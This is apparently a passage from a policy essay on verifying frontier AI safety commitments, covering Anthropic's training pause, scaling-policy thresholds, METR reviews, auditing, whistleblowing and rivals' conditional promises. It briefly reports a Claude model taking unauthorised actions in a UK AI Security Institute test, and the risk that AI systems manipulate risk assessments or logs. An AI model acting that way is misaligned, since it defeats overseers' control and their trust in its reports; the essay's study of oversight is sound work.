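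A halt in training is easier to see, but meters would not show the reason for it. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In one of them, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Outsiders learned of the pause around the start of September, when Anthropic disclosed it. An inspector with a power meter might have noticed less training, or nothing if the chips went to other work.

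The safety practices that are easiest to see may also matter least. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Customers would notice if it released one anyway, but they can't see which models its staff use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of two other measures the company had announced. Delaying a large training run by six weeks, which chip monitoring might detect, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. Waiting 14 days before using each new model to help build the next would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up, but chip counts would not show whether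 it had. Both figures are medians from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

### When honest experts disagree

Two engineers with the same records should agree on whether a training run exceeded a cap, but they may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to keep using. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case that the company's models won't cause a catastrophe through misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind is "very unlikely". An expert could study the same evidence, think "somewhat unlikely" was more accurate, and conclude that the company should have stopped using the models.

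Experts have already disagreed about one of Anthropic's thresholds. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, calls for stronger precautions once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. This threshold can be met if AI progress runs at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a major cause. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the compute, used three times as efficiently), so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

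The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would give a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

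On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the filing, which Anthropic has partly kept secret. If a treaty had required companies to stop at this threshold, a rival could have sincerely accused Anthropic of a violation last summer, and Anthropic could have sincerely denied it.

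### From a goal to a claim that someone can check

Some of these disputes would disappear if parties promised something more specific. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November.

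China's formula that AI must stay under human control is a goal of this kind. To turn it into a checkable claim, the parties would have to decide which systems it covers, what those systems must not do, and which records would show whether they had done it. For example, the claim might be that in March, no model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP changed the company's training code unless a named employee approved the change. An auditor could compare the log of changes with the approvals. But the claim would be true even if the employee approved thousands of changes without reading them, which would defeat its purpose.

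Anthropic has narrowed one of its own goals in a similar way. It wanted to find weaknesses in its safeguards before attackers did. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. It completed the goal in October 2026, three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. An outsider with the data could check that result. But it covers only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had succeeded.

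Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the first relies on people with access, the second on mathematics and the third on equipment in the data centre. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. The claims and ratings below are illustrations and do not come from Shih and colleagues.

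| Approach | A claim it could check | Maturity | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Outside evaluators saw all the results of the dangerous-capability tests before the company used the model | In use, but only where a company invites it | The tests may have missed a dangerous ability |
| Proof-based | The model answering users is the one that passed the tests | Possible for samples of work, but slow | The company may use another model that it never tested |
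| Infrastructure-based | No more than 10 gigabytes a day left the building that holds the weights | Small pilots | A thief may have carried the weights out on a disk |

The last claim would be useful because model weights are large. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, so a thief would need at least 20 days to send them out. For claims about the most sensitive work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that governments would first have to invest heavily in data centre security.

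Besides identifying a model, mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model does what it is supposed to do, as Dong notes. But it cannot yet show that a frontier model is safe, so people would still have to judge whether the test results justified using the model.

### What auditors can miss or keep quiet

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to make clear what each kind of audit can and cannot establish. The first level would be a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Such a scale would help foreign governments, which might otherwise mistake a quick document review for a thorough investigation.

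The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors, and an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or whose success depends entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

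Even an independent auditor may be unable to publish what it knows. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Officials in Beijing would therefore have to take METR's word for much of that evidence. Seeing all of it might not convince them either, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

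Dario Amodei has admitted that Anthropic's reports have a similar problem. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote in a September essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with the independent evaluators he had proposed, who get roughly the same access as an employee. He wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company.

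Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what these evaluators could monitor: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. If rivals published the same figures and outsiders confirmed them, companies could compare their pace and see whether the others were slowing down, which no company can learn from its own figures alone.

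Auditors will also increasingly depend on evidence that AI has helped to produce. Anthropic's policy says that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should take seriously the possibility that those systems have manipulated it. An auditor who asked the company's own model to search its logs would run the same risk.

### What whistleblowers can add

Employees may know that their company skipped a test or ignored a warning, even if it told auditors otherwise. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and choose among recipients. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But formal reports go to Anthropic's own officers and board, and the company decides whether to tell the public.

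Better security can leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information may be too sensitive to share more widely. That is a reasonable precaution against theft, but it reduces the number of people who could notice if a public report left out something important.

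Whistleblowers can be wrong. An engineer who thinks the company skipped a test may not know that another team ran it, and one who rejects a safety argument may be reporting a disagreement rather than a violation. Silence from staff is also weak evidence of compliance, since they may own shares that would lose value after a scandal.

### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

A company deciding how cautious to be while its rivals keep building faces the same problem as a government in a pause. Anthropic has changed its answer to this problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals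 from what it recommends for the whole industry.

For example, Anthropic still promises on its own to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop thieves working for most governments is now among the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its main reason is that if it held back alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

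Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger and persuade others to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The American government had shifted its attention towards competitiveness. A RAND report had described the highest standard of security, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

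The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was still current in early December, according to Anthropic. Its Appendix A describes how the company would respond to its rivals in three scenarios. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

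| Scenario | What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
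| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Appendix A does not attach a probability to "clear" or "strong" evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information and have to use its judgment. It hopes that other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, meaning evidence that outsiders can understand and assess. No outsider decides whether a scenario applies. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

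The first promise would require Anthropic to know about its rivals' unreleased models and research plans. Its November filing suggests it may be close to having a highly capable model, but there is little sign that it is alone. Ball reports that Amodei described AI systems as already helping to build better ones across the industry. In June, Anthropic described training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz (2026). Triggering the promise would require something like confirmed figures on research automation from every serious competitor, including those in China. A leader also has a reason not to look very hard for clear evidence, because finding it would oblige the leader to stop.

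The second promise is hard to trigger because it covers all competitors with such models. If Anthropic were 90% sure about each of five companies, and these judgments were independent, it would be only 0.9⁵, or 59%, sure about all five. One secretive company could keep the promise from applying. Suitable evidence would be a review of each company at least as deep as METR's review of Anthropic. In March, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that even explained in a structured way why it decided to proceed with its models.

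The second promise would also do little to start cooperation. If every company adopted only this promise, each could wait for the others to show they were careful, and all could carry on as before without breaking it, which is the bad outcome of a stag hunt. Anthropic's unconditional plans and published reports partly remedy this by giving rivals something to respond to.

The promise to match a better safeguard is the easiest to trigger today. If a competitor published a more effective filter for dangerous requests, with test results and running costs, Anthropic could build one and check the results itself. It would have more trouble learning about a competitor's security measures, which companies keep secret for good reason. But this promise is also the weakest, because Anthropic can keep it without slowing down.

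### Can a company revise a commitment and still be bound by it?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a personal essay. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, which had always allowed for weaker commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepted that vague and flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but he thought rigid promises in a fast-changing field could tie a company to measures that no longer helped safety. He wanted it to be hard to abandon a good policy for a bad reason, without making every policy change hard.

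Critics reply that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can rewrite it. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that some now trust its other promises less. The old policy did have an exception in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases where any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky is therefore right about what the policy said, though the critics are right about the impression it gave.

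Later events support both sides. Anthropic issued four more versions by July, two of which changed the automated-research threshold that it later said it had met. It publishes every change, but can wait until the day the change takes effect. A rival that had slowed down because Anthropic promised to do the same might therefore get no warning, whereas arms control treaties usually require months of notice before a party withdraws. On the other hand, Anthropic paused some training last summer, months after it had dropped its general promise to pause, which is some evidence that a company can be cautious without a binding rule. But Anthropic disclosed the pause afterwards, so its rivals could not respond by pausing too.

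Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exit, which would tempt it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks and reasoning, which they prefer. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still think dropping the promise lost something, because a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have moved others to act.

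They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. If the main problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. An auditor could check staffing fairly easily, although a large safety team does not guarantee a safe model.

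### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat their rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what others do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, ensure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was less specific. It said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Either company may have revised its wording since.

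OpenAI's clause starts from strong safeguards and lets the company weaken them if a rival is careless. Anthropic's old policy worked the same way. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. So when the companies have little evidence about one another, OpenAI should keep its stronger safeguards, but Anthropic need not go beyond its own plans.

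The evidence that would trigger each clause also differs. Everyone can see when a rival releases a powerful model, and outsiders can test at least some of its safeguards. Hardly anyone can see whether all the leading companies are managing their internal models well. But if many companies copied OpenAI's approach, one careless release might allow a second company to weaken its safeguards, which could give a third company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the careless developer would limit the damage, as long as outsiders could check that OpenAI had met that condition.
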